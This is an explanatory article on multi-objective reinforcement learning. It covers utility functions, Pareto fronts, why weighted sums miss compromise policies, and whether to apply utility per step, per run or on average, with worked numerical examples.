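# Learning policies for unknown, non-linear preferences over conflicting objectives

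## What does it mean to train an agent before its user's preferences are known?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act well on several goals, which usually conflict. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a hydroelectric dam, whose operator wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. Training often has to start before anyone has said how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Until someone does, no single behaviour counts as best, so the program has to prepare for several possible answers.

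### Reinforcement learning with one reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes decisions) acts on an environment. At each step the agent observes the state (a description of the current situation), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given situation, or stochastic, choosing with some randomness.

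The return is the sum of the rewards over one run of a policy. Researchers usually discount it: they multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, and it favours early rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so an agent does slightly better by collecting it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

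Because of chance, one policy can produce different returns on different runs. Its expected return, or value, is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard aim is to find a policy with the highest value. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Values in an MDP are single numbers, so given any two policies, either one is better or they tie.

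### From a number to a vector

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) changes one item on that list, the reward function, which now yields a vector with one number per objective. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes a self-driving car that approaches a speed bump, with speed, cost saving and comfort as its objectives. Braking yields (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating yields (5, −0.2, −1). The vector return is the sum of the reward vectors over a run, objective by objective, and the policy's value vector is the average of that return over all runs.

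One policy can be better than another on speed and worse on comfort, and the MOMDP doesn't specify which is better overall. A utility function makes them comparable by turning each vector of objective scores into one number for how good it is for a user. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, and using one is called linear scalarisation. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a passenger with a bad back, a tight budget and plenty of time, whose weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for cost and 0.4 for comfort. With these weights, braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) stress in *It's a matter of timescale* that, for utilities that are not weighted sums, it also matters whether one applies them to each step, each whole run or the average over runs.

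Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) argue in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that replacing the reward vector with a single reward from the start takes two steps. Somebody has to choose the utility function, and then build an ordinary MDP in which each policy's expected return equals its utility. The first step fails if nobody knows the utility function yet. The second can fail even when the function is known, if it is not a weighted sum. Their argument is a reply to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number.

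Hayes and colleagues add practical objections to a single reward. An engineer who designs one for the dam guesses a penalty for floods, trains the agent, looks at the result and adjusts the guess. The engineer stops at the first acceptable behaviour and never sees the alternatives. This process also leaves the engineer to decide how much flooding a kilowatt-hour is worth, which should be the government's decision. A single score also does little to explain the agent's behaviour afterwards. If a household robot smashes a vase, its owner learns little from being told that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. With separate scores, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and could disagree with that trade-off.

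Some evidence suggests that guessing the user's preferences reduces performance. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results, while the second tried several utility functions and found better policies. Since this is only one application and the first controller did work, the comparison illustrates the possible loss but doesn't show how large it usually is.

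### Why the trade-off may be missing

Users may be unable to state their preferences in advance. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but block a beautiful view. Pricing the view by the fall in nearby house prices would require people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. Decision analysts therefore normally present the alternatives first.

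The trade-off may also change. In another of their examples, a transport authority can convert both delays and pollution into money, but the price of pollution credits changes every day and the system is too complex to replan daily. Priorities for military equipment that takes a decade to build also change with the government. An agent that starts adapting only after such a change will behave poorly until it has adapted.

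Or there may be many users. Farmers want the reservoir full in spring, while people on the shore want it low enough not to flood. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for AI systems that serve a varied public, where the user changes from one session to the next.

A harder objection is that there may be no trade-off to discover. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that standard utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person faced with any two options prefers one or is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who built that theory, doubted the assumption themselves. Someone who compares a faster drive with a safer one may sincerely answer "neither", and Drago and colleagues treat that answer as information about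 where the objectives conflict instead of discarding it as an error. Roijers and colleagues' partial reply is that one policy eventually has to run, and whoever picks it has made the trade-off, even if only in their head. This seems right about any single choice, but it doesn't show that the same person would choose consistently the next time, as a fixed utility function assumes.

### One policy or a set

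Researchers sort these situations into scenarios. Roijers and colleagues described the first three in the table below, and Hayes and colleagues added the rest.

| Scenario | The user's utility during training | Training produces | How the final policy is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known utility | Known and fixed | One policy | No choice remains |
| Unknown utility | Unknown, but explicit later | A set | The utility function, once revealed, picks the best |
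| Decision support | Hard or impossible to state | A set | The user inspects the options and picks |
| Interactive decision support | Learned from the user along the way | One policy | The user's answers steer the training |
| Dynamic utility | Changes over time | A set | The current utility picks, again and again |
| Review and adjust | Uncertain and liable to change | A set | The user picks, reviews the pick and may revise it |

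When training produces a set of policies, the process has three phases: learning, selection and execution. Learning a set takes more computation than learning one policy, but it happens only once, in advance. With pollution credits, the authority computes policies that cover every possible price, and each morning it looks up the one that suits that day's price.

One network can represent a whole set of policies. Such a network, called a preference-conditioned policy, takes the desired trade-off as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to safety, travel time and energy use in trucks, with weighted sums as the utilities. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) applies it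 to a family of non-linear utilities.

### Preferences that are not weighted sums

Many ordinary preferences do not fit a weighted sum, in which one more unit of comfort is always worth the same amount of speed, however much of either the passenger already has.

Some users need a minimum score on one objective before they care about improving another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define an objective that first brings one score up to a threshold and only then maximises another. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a softer version. A mining company earns money on each unit it digs up, but if it digs too little to fill its contracts, it pays a penalty and suffers damage to its reputation, h. Nobody can put a figure on h, so the agent learns a good policy for each of many values of h, and the managers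 compare the results before choosing a policy.

Other users want balance. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company that has two large clients and can't neglect either. Its utility is the smaller of the two clients' delivery totals, so extra parcels for the client who is already ahead add nothing.

Diminishing returns are probably the most familiar case. To simulate users, *ParetoChat* (2026), a study of a chat interface for choosing between trade-offs, includes a utility in which improving an objective adds value at a rate of 2w(z* − z) per unit, where w is the objective's weight, z its current level and z* its ideal level. If w and z* are both 1, the rate is 1.6 at z = 0.2 but only 0.2 at z = 0.9.

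Risk aversion can arise even with one objective. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, yet many people would take the sure 5. A concave utility function, which flattens as the amount grows, can represent this preference. Under a square-root utility, for instance, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Daniel Bernoulli saw the same flattening in the value of money, where each extra coin matters less to someone who already has many.

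Utility functions cannot represent every preference. A user might put safety strictly first and let speed decide only between equally safe policies. No function from pairs of real numbers to single real numbers reproduces that ranking in full, because any gain in safety, however small, must outweigh every possible gain in speed. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024) observed that the field had not yet worked out which preferences a utility function can express, and set out to do so.

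### Dominance, fronts and coverage sets

An agent can discard some policies even when it doesn't know the user's utility function. One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, (5, 3) dominates (5, 2), but (5, 3) and (4, 6) do not dominate each other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that no other achievable value vector dominates.

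Discarding dominated policies is safe if utility is strictly increasing, meaning that more of one objective with no less of the others always makes the user better off. Roijers and colleagues call this a minimal demand and find it hard to think of a natural exception. A later paper on utility-based reinforcement learning, with several of the same authors, gives one: an agent that gathers resources alongside others should perhaps stop when it has enough, and its utility then falls as it collects more. Discarding dominated policies therefore assumes something about the user's preferences, though the assumption looks harmless for most objectives.

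A coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every utility function in a given class. It can leave out duplicates, so a problem can have several coverage sets. How large the set must be depends on the class. A coverage set for all weighted sums with positive weights is called a convex coverage set, and a finite one always exists if the MOMDP has finitely many states and actions. The Pareto front, by contrast, can be infinite when stochastic policies are available. A convex coverage set takes less computation, but it can omit policies on the Pareto front that are not optimal for any weighted sum.

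Which set should the agent learn, then? An older, "axiomatic" approach simply declares the Pareto front to be the solution. Roijers and colleagues argue instead for a utility-based approach, which derives the solution from what people know about the user, and Hayes and colleagues turn it into a procedure:

1. Collect whatever is known about the user's utility.
2. Decide which policies are acceptable. Patients, for example, would probably object to a policy that picks their medicine at random.
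3. Work out from this which policy or set of policies counts as a solution.
4. Choose an algorithm that finds it.
5. If the solution is a set, design a way for the user to choose from it.

If the objectives are quantities of goods for sale on an open market, utility is the sum of each amount times its price, and a convex coverage set is enough. Computing the whole Pareto front would waste effort on policies that no seller wants. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) writes in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that most methods for MOMDPs now use a utility function. But if the designers assume that utility is a weighted sum and the user wants a balance between objectives, the set may not contain the policy that the user would have chosen.

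### Three routes

Roijers and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both, and who prefers the last because it goes some way towards satisfying different clients. A version with numbers is small enough to work through by hand. An agent chooses once between three routes, and chance plays no part in what each route yields:

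- Route A yields (10, 0).
- Route B yields (0, 10).
- Route C yields (4, 4).

The numbers can stand for parcels delivered to two customers. The user's utility is the smaller of the two.

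## When does a weighted sum of objectives miss good policies?

No weighted sum selects route C. If the first number has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0 to 1, route A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The better of A and B always scores at least 5. But the user's utility is the smaller of the two numbers, which is 4 for C and 0 for A and B. A and B form a convex coverage set, so an agent that prepared for every possible weighting would offer this user only those two routes.

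### Dents in the front

On a graph with one objective on each axis, points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximising the score means pushing that line outwards, without changing its slope, until it touches the last available point. For the three routes, that point is A or B, or both if w = ½. It is never C, because C lies behind the straight segment between A and B. C's two numbers add up to 8, while those of every point on the segment add up to 10. A compromise route could still win. If C yielded (6, 6), it would lie in front of the segment and have the highest score for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

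Researchers call a front with such a dent non-convex, or concave. In optimisation generally, a common reference for the problem is *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). In reinforcement learning, *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) argues that scalarisation has fundamental limitations as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies, and that a learning system should instead produce a set of solutions that approximates the front.

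### Randomising fills the dents

Fifteen years later, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*. They showed that every Pareto-optimal value vector is optimal for some weights in MOMDPs with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and no fixed end, provided the agent may use any stationary stochastic policy. A stationary policy applies the same probabilities whenever the agent is in the same state. Under these conditions, the set of achievable value vectors is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so it has no dents.

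The three routes show how both results can be true. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B averages (5, 5), which dominates C's (4, 4). C is on the Pareto front only if the agent must choose a route without randomizing.

For a single choice this is obvious. Over many steps it isn't, because what the agent does in one state changes how often it reaches the others. If it mixes two policies half and half in every state, its value is generally not halfway between theirs. The proof gets round this by mixing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later steps discounted:

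x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The policy's value vector is 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of x(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R(s, a) is the reward vector. Value is therefore linear in x.
2. A non-negative x is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it balances: the weight on each state must equal (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the weight that flows in from other states and from the state itself.
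3. These conditions are linear too. If two occupancy measures satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two.
4. The averaged measure gives a single stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total weight on s. By step 1, its value vector is the same weighted average of the two original value vectors.

The weights come from a separation argument. If v is a Pareto-optimal value vector, the vectors that exceed it on every objective form a quadrant with its corner at v, and none of them is achievable. This quadrant and the achievable set are both convex, so some straight line through v separates them. The line's slope gives the weights, some of which may be zero, and no achievable vector scores higher than v under those weights. Conversely, any policy that is optimal for strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal.

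Lu and colleagues point out that their convexity result follows from what Kallenberg proved about occupancy measures in 1983. Others had also shown convexity for policies that change over time, and Vamplew and co-authors had shown it for agents that draw one deterministic policy at random and stick to it. The 2023 paper extends the conclusion to the stationary stochastic policies that modern algorithms normally learn. It corrects a belief that was true for deterministic policies but had been applied far more widely.

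### Corners and edges

The set of occupancy measures is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in many dimensions. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) worked out its geometry for long-run average costs, assuming that every stationary policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

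Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A policy that randomises in some state it keeps visiting is a blend of two policies that differ only there, so its occupancy measure lies strictly between theirs and can't be a corner. The policies at two corners that share an edge differ in exactly one state. To reach a point on the edge, the agent randomises only in that state.

The right probability depends on how often each policy visits the state. Suppose one policy is in that state on 20% of steps and its neighbour on 40%. After the first policy's action, the agent takes 5 steps on average to return to the state, compared with 2.5 after the neighbour's. To land halfway along the edge, it should therefore take the first policy's action on only one visit in three.

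Value vectors depend linearly on occupancy measures, so they also form a polytope, and the Pareto front lies on its surface. This makes an exact search possible. With 10 states and 5 actions there are almost 10 million deterministic policies, but each has at most 40 neighbours that differ from it in one state. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) proved that a similar neighbour property holds for almost all MOMDPs with discounted rewards. Their algorithm solves one weighted problem to find a first corner, checks its neighbours, works out which faces around it belong to the front, and repeats this at each new corner.

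With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners by straight lines completes the front. With three or more, it isn't clear from the corners alone which edges and faces belong to the front, so the algorithm has to test them. It recovered the whole front in trials with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three objectives. These are tiny problems, and the method requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

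### Knife edges and ties

The same geometry explains why weighted sums disappoint in practice even where the theorem holds. Lu and colleagues use an example with two states, in which the agent has an even chance of being in either state at the next step, whatever it does. In the first state it chooses between rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in the second between (10, 1) and (5, 2). The discount factor is 0.5. If the agent starts in the first state, the four deterministic policies work out as follows, with w as the weight on the first objective:

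| Reward chosen in the first state | Reward chosen in the second state | Value vector | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | w up to 1/6 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | w from 1/6 to 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | w from 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | no w |

The policy in the bottom row is like route C. None of the other three policies dominates it, but mixtures of the two policies above it do. The front consists of the top three value vectors and the two segments that join them.

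Infinitely many policies lie along those segments, and each is optimal only if w is exactly 1/6 or 1/2. A randomly chosen weight will almost never equal either value. Even at w = 1/2, every policy on the segment from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) scores 7.25, so a learner may return any of them.

A user who wants balance is likely to want a policy in such a place. If utility is the smaller of the two values, the best policy here yields (7.25, 7.25), which the agent reaches by choosing (5, 1) on one in eight visits to the first state. The best corner gives this user a utility of 6.5, which is not much worse. With the three routes, the coin toss gives the same user 5, while the corners give 0.

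Most algorithms make the problem worse because they favour deterministic policies. This is harmless in an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in an MOMDP it excludes nearly all of the front.

Trying more weights is an inefficient way to find the missed policies. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that is penalised for each message it sends and sends one only when enough time has passed since the last successful update. With a 30% chance that a message gets through, one such rule is optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, so every penalty tried in that range gives the same policy. When they replaced the fixed penalty with an S-shaped one, the best policy lay on an edge, between two neighbouring rules.

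### Rounding off the corners

Lu and colleagues propose bending the flat faces by adding a bonus, αf(π(s)), to every objective at every step. π(s) is the policy's action probabilities in state s, f is a strongly concave function (one that curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and α sets the size of the bonus. They chose entropy as f, which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. With the bonus, each set of positive weights has exactly one optimal value vector, and a small change in the weights changes that vector only a little.

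With the entropy bonus, the agent picks each of the three routes with a probability proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 1 and w = 0.5, it averages about (4.84, 4.84), which is below (5, 5) because it sometimes takes route C. Raising w to 0.51 moves the average to about (5.27, 4.42), whereas an ordinary weighted sum would jump to (10, 0). A smaller bonus makes the agent take route C less often but makes the average more sensitive to w. With α = 0.1, the average is almost exactly (5, 5) at w = 0.5 and about (8.81, 1.19) at w = 0.51.

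Their algorithm, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), trains one preference-conditioned policy with this bonus. They tested it on four simulated robots, with objectives such as moving forward, saving effort and staying upright. Each method was trained five times from different random seeds, and each test used ten random sets of weights. CAPQL scored higher than the earlier weighted-sum methods on all four robots, learned faster and varied less between seeds. On the hopping robot, a larger α made training faster and steadier, but at α = 0.8 the final performance fell.

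These tests don't show how well CAPQL serves a user who wants balance between objectives, because the score was a weighted sum. The weights also stayed within 22.5 degrees of one central direction, which left out extreme trade-offs. Two of the three rival methods could choose from only a few settings for each joint, so the fairest comparison is with the third, which had continuous control like CAPQL.

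Newer results are less favorable to CAPQL. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own method, D³PO, using hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates above a fixed reference point. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, CAPQL reached a hypervolume of 169,000 and D³PO reached 403,000. CAPQL had collapsed to a single policy on this task, producing the same policy for all weights.

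D³PO also uses weighted sums, so its lead can't come from a different kind of utility. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that other methods combine the objectives too early. During training, an agent estimates how much better or worse than usual each action was. If an action did well on one objective and badly on another, adding the two estimates early can leave almost nothing to learn from. In their experiments, this cancelled 60–65% of the signal. D³PO computes a separate, limited update for each objective and applies the weights only afterwards. It also penalises the network for behaving too similarly under different weights.

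A user who weights two objectives equally is indifferent to a gain on one that matches the loss on the other, so cancellation isn't in itself an error. Removing the parts of D³PO one at a time gives better evidence that part of the apparent limit of weighted sums is a training problem. Without late weighting, or without the penalty for similar behaviour, D³PO also collapsed to a single policy on the humanoid. Solving the training problem gives users with linear preferences a better set of policies, but doesn't by itself show which weights lead to the balanced policy.

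### Measuring the distance to an ideal

Another response is to replace the weighted sum. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Chebyshev scalarisation to the field. It starts from a utopian point z, which combines the best value seen so far on each objective, plus a small constant. For each action, the agent computes the largest weighted shortfall from that point,

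max over objectives o of wₒ|Qₒ(s, a) − zₒ|,

where Qₒ(s, a) is the estimated return on objective o after taking action a in state s. It then picks the action for which this number is smallest.

With z = (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 5 for A and B and 3 for C, so C wins. C also wins for every other w between 0.375 and 0.625. The rule can therefore pick points in dents, at least when there is only one choice to make. Over several steps it loses its guarantee, because the usual step-by-step methods rely on adding up values from each step, and the largest shortfall of a whole run is not the sum of the shortfalls at each step.

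The first results for the Chebyshev rule were encouraging. Van Moffaert and colleagues tested it against the linear rule on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. They found 8 of the 10 Pareto-optimal deterministic policies with the Chebyshev rule and 2 with the linear one. On a harder task with three objectives, they found 38 and 25, respectively.

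In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) ran a new comparison with standardised software. They trained a separate agent for each set of weights, using 11 sets for two objectives and 64 for three, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights because it stores a set of non-dominated value vectors for each state and action. The two tasks were a concave version of Deep Sea Treasure and Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal.

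| Task and measure | Linear | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, policies found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Four-Room, policies found | 12 | 9 | not run | unknown |
| Four-Room, hypervolume | 71.38 | 49 | not run | unknown |

(For Four-Room, the paper's discussion gives 14 and 11 policies instead of 12 and 9, which leaves the gap the same.)

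In Deep Sea Treasure, the Chebyshev rule barely improved on the linear one and fell well short of the 8 policies reported in 2013. The two studies used different treasure values, exploration schedules and training lengths, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Both rules also lost good policies found earlier in training. In Four-Room, the linear rule did clearly better. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the front there is not dented everywhere, and observed that the linear agents concentrated on one kind of shape while the Chebyshev agents tended to balance the other two. Nobody knows the true front for this task, so we can't tell from this comparison how much either rule missed. Pareto Q-learning needed too much memory to run on it.

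The linear rule found only 2 of the 10 policies, but those two are enough if the user accepts results averaged over many runs. One fetches the nearest treasure, with a discounted value of (1, −1), and the other fetches the most distant, with (18.61, −8.64). One of the policies it missed yields (13.71, −8.33). A submarine that heads for the distant treasure on 72% of its runs and for the nearest on the rest also averages 13.71 in treasure, with a time penalty of 6.51 instead of 8.33.

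### Where the old limit still applies

The classic limit fully applies again when the agent may use only deterministic policies. An operator may need a machine to do the same thing every time. The restriction can also come from the software, without anyone having chosen it. The Q-learning agents in the comparison above end up taking the best-scoring action in each state, so the convexity theorem doesn't describe the policies they can return.

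Randomising may not help either if the agent can't use every stationary policy. Suppose it passes two junctions, can't tell them apart and can't remember its first turn. Two left turns yield (10, 0), two right turns yield (0, 10), and one of each yields nothing. If the agent turns left with probability p each time, its value vector is (10p², 10(1 − p)²), which is (2.5, 2.5) at p = ½. Any weighted sum of these two numbers is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no weights select a mixture, though a user who wants balance would prefer one. An agent with a little memory could toss a coin once, stick to the result and average (5, 5). A neural network too small to represent some policies could make the set of achievable values non-convex in the same way.

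Finally, the theorem is about averages, but a user may care about each run. An agent that tosses a coin each day to choose between A and B delivers (5, 5) on average, but each day one customer gets ten parcels and the other gets none. If utility depends on each day's deliveries, the coin toss is always worth 0, while Route C is worth 4 even though it doesn't maximize any weighted sum.

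## Should utility be applied to each step, each outcome or the average?

The better choice between Route C and the daily coin toss depends on whether the user applies the utility function to each day's parcels or to the average over many days. Designers therefore have to decide when to apply the function as well as which function to use.

### Three criteria

Let Rₜ be the reward vector at step t, G = Σₜ γᵗRₜ the vector return of one run, u the utility function and E[·] the average over all runs that a policy can produce. The utility function can go in three places:

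- Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the returns first and then applies the utility function: u(E[G]).
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to the return of each run and then averages: E[u(G)].
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) applies the utility function to the reward vector at every step and then sums: E[Σₜ γᵗu(Rₜ)].

For a weighted sum, u(x) = w·x, the three are equal:

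w·E[G] = E[w·G] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·Rₜ]

Adding, weighting and averaging give the same result in any order, so researchers who work only with weighted sums never have to choose.

If u is concave, Jensen's inequality gives E[u(G)] ≤ u(E[G]), so the ESR value is at most the SER value. A straight line between two points on a concave curve lies on or below the curve. The average of two utilities is a point on that line, while the utility of the average is on the curve. The inequality reverses if u is convex, meaning that it curves upwards.

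ESR and SER can rank policies differently. In the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, a square-root utility ranks the sure 5 higher under ESR but the gamble higher under SER, because √5.5 is more than √5. With a single objective, SER ranks policies by their plain average under any increasing utility function, so it can't express risk aversion.

RSR has no fixed place in this order. With a square-root utility, two steps that each yield 4 are worth √4 + √4 = 4 under RSR but only √8 ≈ 2.83 under ESR. When utility is the smaller of two numbers, RSR is never higher than ESR, because under RSR a later step cannot make up for a shortage in an earlier one.

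Two rounds of the route choice, without discounting, separate all three criteria:

| Plan | Possible totals | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (10, 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C twice | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A new coin toss between A and B each round | (20, 0), (10, 10) or (0, 20) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| One coin toss, then the same route twice | (20, 0) or (0, 20) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the third row, the middle outcome has probability ½ and the others ¼ each, so ESR is ½ × 10 = 5. C ranks first only under RSR. Under SER, taking turns reliably scores the same as leaving one customer with nothing for two rounds in a row.

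### Which criterion fits which situation

SER suits a user who runs the same policy many times and depends on the average. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé's *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* gives the example of a mining company that supplies several minerals to its customers and cares about the average amount of each. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs a day and watches average power use, throughput and delay.

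A patient with a serious illness goes through a course of treatment once. An average over many imaginary treatments, some with a full recovery and some with terrible side effects, is of little use to them, so ESR fits better. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the same holds for an offshore wind farm, which a government builds once.

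Using a policy repeatedly isn't enough to make SER the right criterion. Roijers and co-authors give the example of commuting. Trips that are quick and comfortable on some days and long and miserable on others may be acceptable on average, but the commuter experiences each trip individually.

RSR fits harm that happens in an instant. In Mertens and colleagues' example of a car collision, the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact. Several light impacts therefore carry less risk than one heavy impact with the same total force, so the utility function has to be applied to each impact before summing.

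RSR can also fail completely. Roijers and co-authors imagine someone who gathers fish at a river and wood in a forest for an evening feast. Grilling one fish takes two units of wood, so utility is the number of fish or half the units of wood (rounded down), whichever is smaller. Every single step is worth 0 on its own, including catching a fish, which yields (1, 0), so an agent that maximises RSR has nothing to learn from. SER fails differently, because it rates a policy as good even if it spends half of all days only fishing and the other half only collecting wood, and so never produces a meal.

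There is a continuum between ESR and SER. Suppose the agent tosses a coin each day and the user cares about the daily average over N days. The expected utility is 0 for N = 1, 2.5 for N = 2 and about 4.6 for N = 100. It approaches SER's 5 as N grows and exceeds Route C's 4 from N = 16. Designers therefore need to ask over what period a surplus can make up for a shortage, not just whether the policy runs once or many times. If each customer's warehouse can hold two weeks of stock, the coin toss is still slightly worse than Route C.

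ESR also requires the agent to keep track of its accrued reward, which is what it has collected so far in the run. If the gatherer is at the river with five steps left and two fish, it should leave for the forest, where four units of wood would be enough for both fish. If it has no fish yet, it should keep fishing for a step or two. In the two-round problem, an agent that can't tell the rounds apart gets at most 8 under ESR, by choosing C both times, while an agent that remembers its first choice can alternate and get 10.

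This sensitivity to the past does not always make an agent cautious. Hayes and colleagues recall that before the 2008 crash many investment bankers had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on returns. A banker who had already made a loss could still earn a bonus only by making increasingly risky bets. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues write in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* that ESR penalises policies that favour different objectives from one run to the next, which is true for concave utilities. But if utility were the larger of the two numbers, one day's coin toss would be worth 10 under ESR and 5 under SER.

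### Three workers and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that choosing between the criteria is a mistake when effects on several timescales matter in the same problem. In radiotherapy, one of their examples, the dose in each session must spare the surrounding organs, and the total over all sessions must kill the tumour. Their numerical example is an invented company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days.

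A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task times (1 − skill), plus random noise, and it can't fall below zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

| Worker | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each worker's utility is an S-shaped score that is close to 1 for doses well below a threshold, ½ at the threshold and close to 0 far above it. The company adds up the three workers' scores. The threshold is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. RSR uses the daily score, ESR the score of each month's total and SER the score of the average monthly total. A fourth method multiplies the results of the other three, so a schedule has to do reasonably well on each.

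No standard algorithm handles all of these, so each criterion got its own:

| Criterion | Algorithm | Schedule it learned |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | Deep Q-network | Workers mostly stay on the task that matches their skill |
| ESR | Policy gradient that uses accrued reward | Workers switch tasks, and each one's monthly dose ends up near 400 |
| SER | Modified proximal policy optimisation | Workers 1 and 2 rotate and stay below 400, while worker 3 takes a far higher dose |
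| All three | Evolution strategy | Some shuffling, with worker 3 on the most toxic task even more often than under SER |

Mertens and colleagues describe the last two schedules as "sacrificing" the least experienced worker. They conclude that the problem is too hard for three people to handle safely, and that an employer who looked only at ESR or RSR might not notice this.

The arithmetic supports the first half of this conclusion. Dividing each worker's daily dose by (1 − skill) and adding the results gives 70 + 25 + 10 = 105 under any schedule. The most even schedule therefore gives each worker a monthly dose of about 406, just over the threshold.

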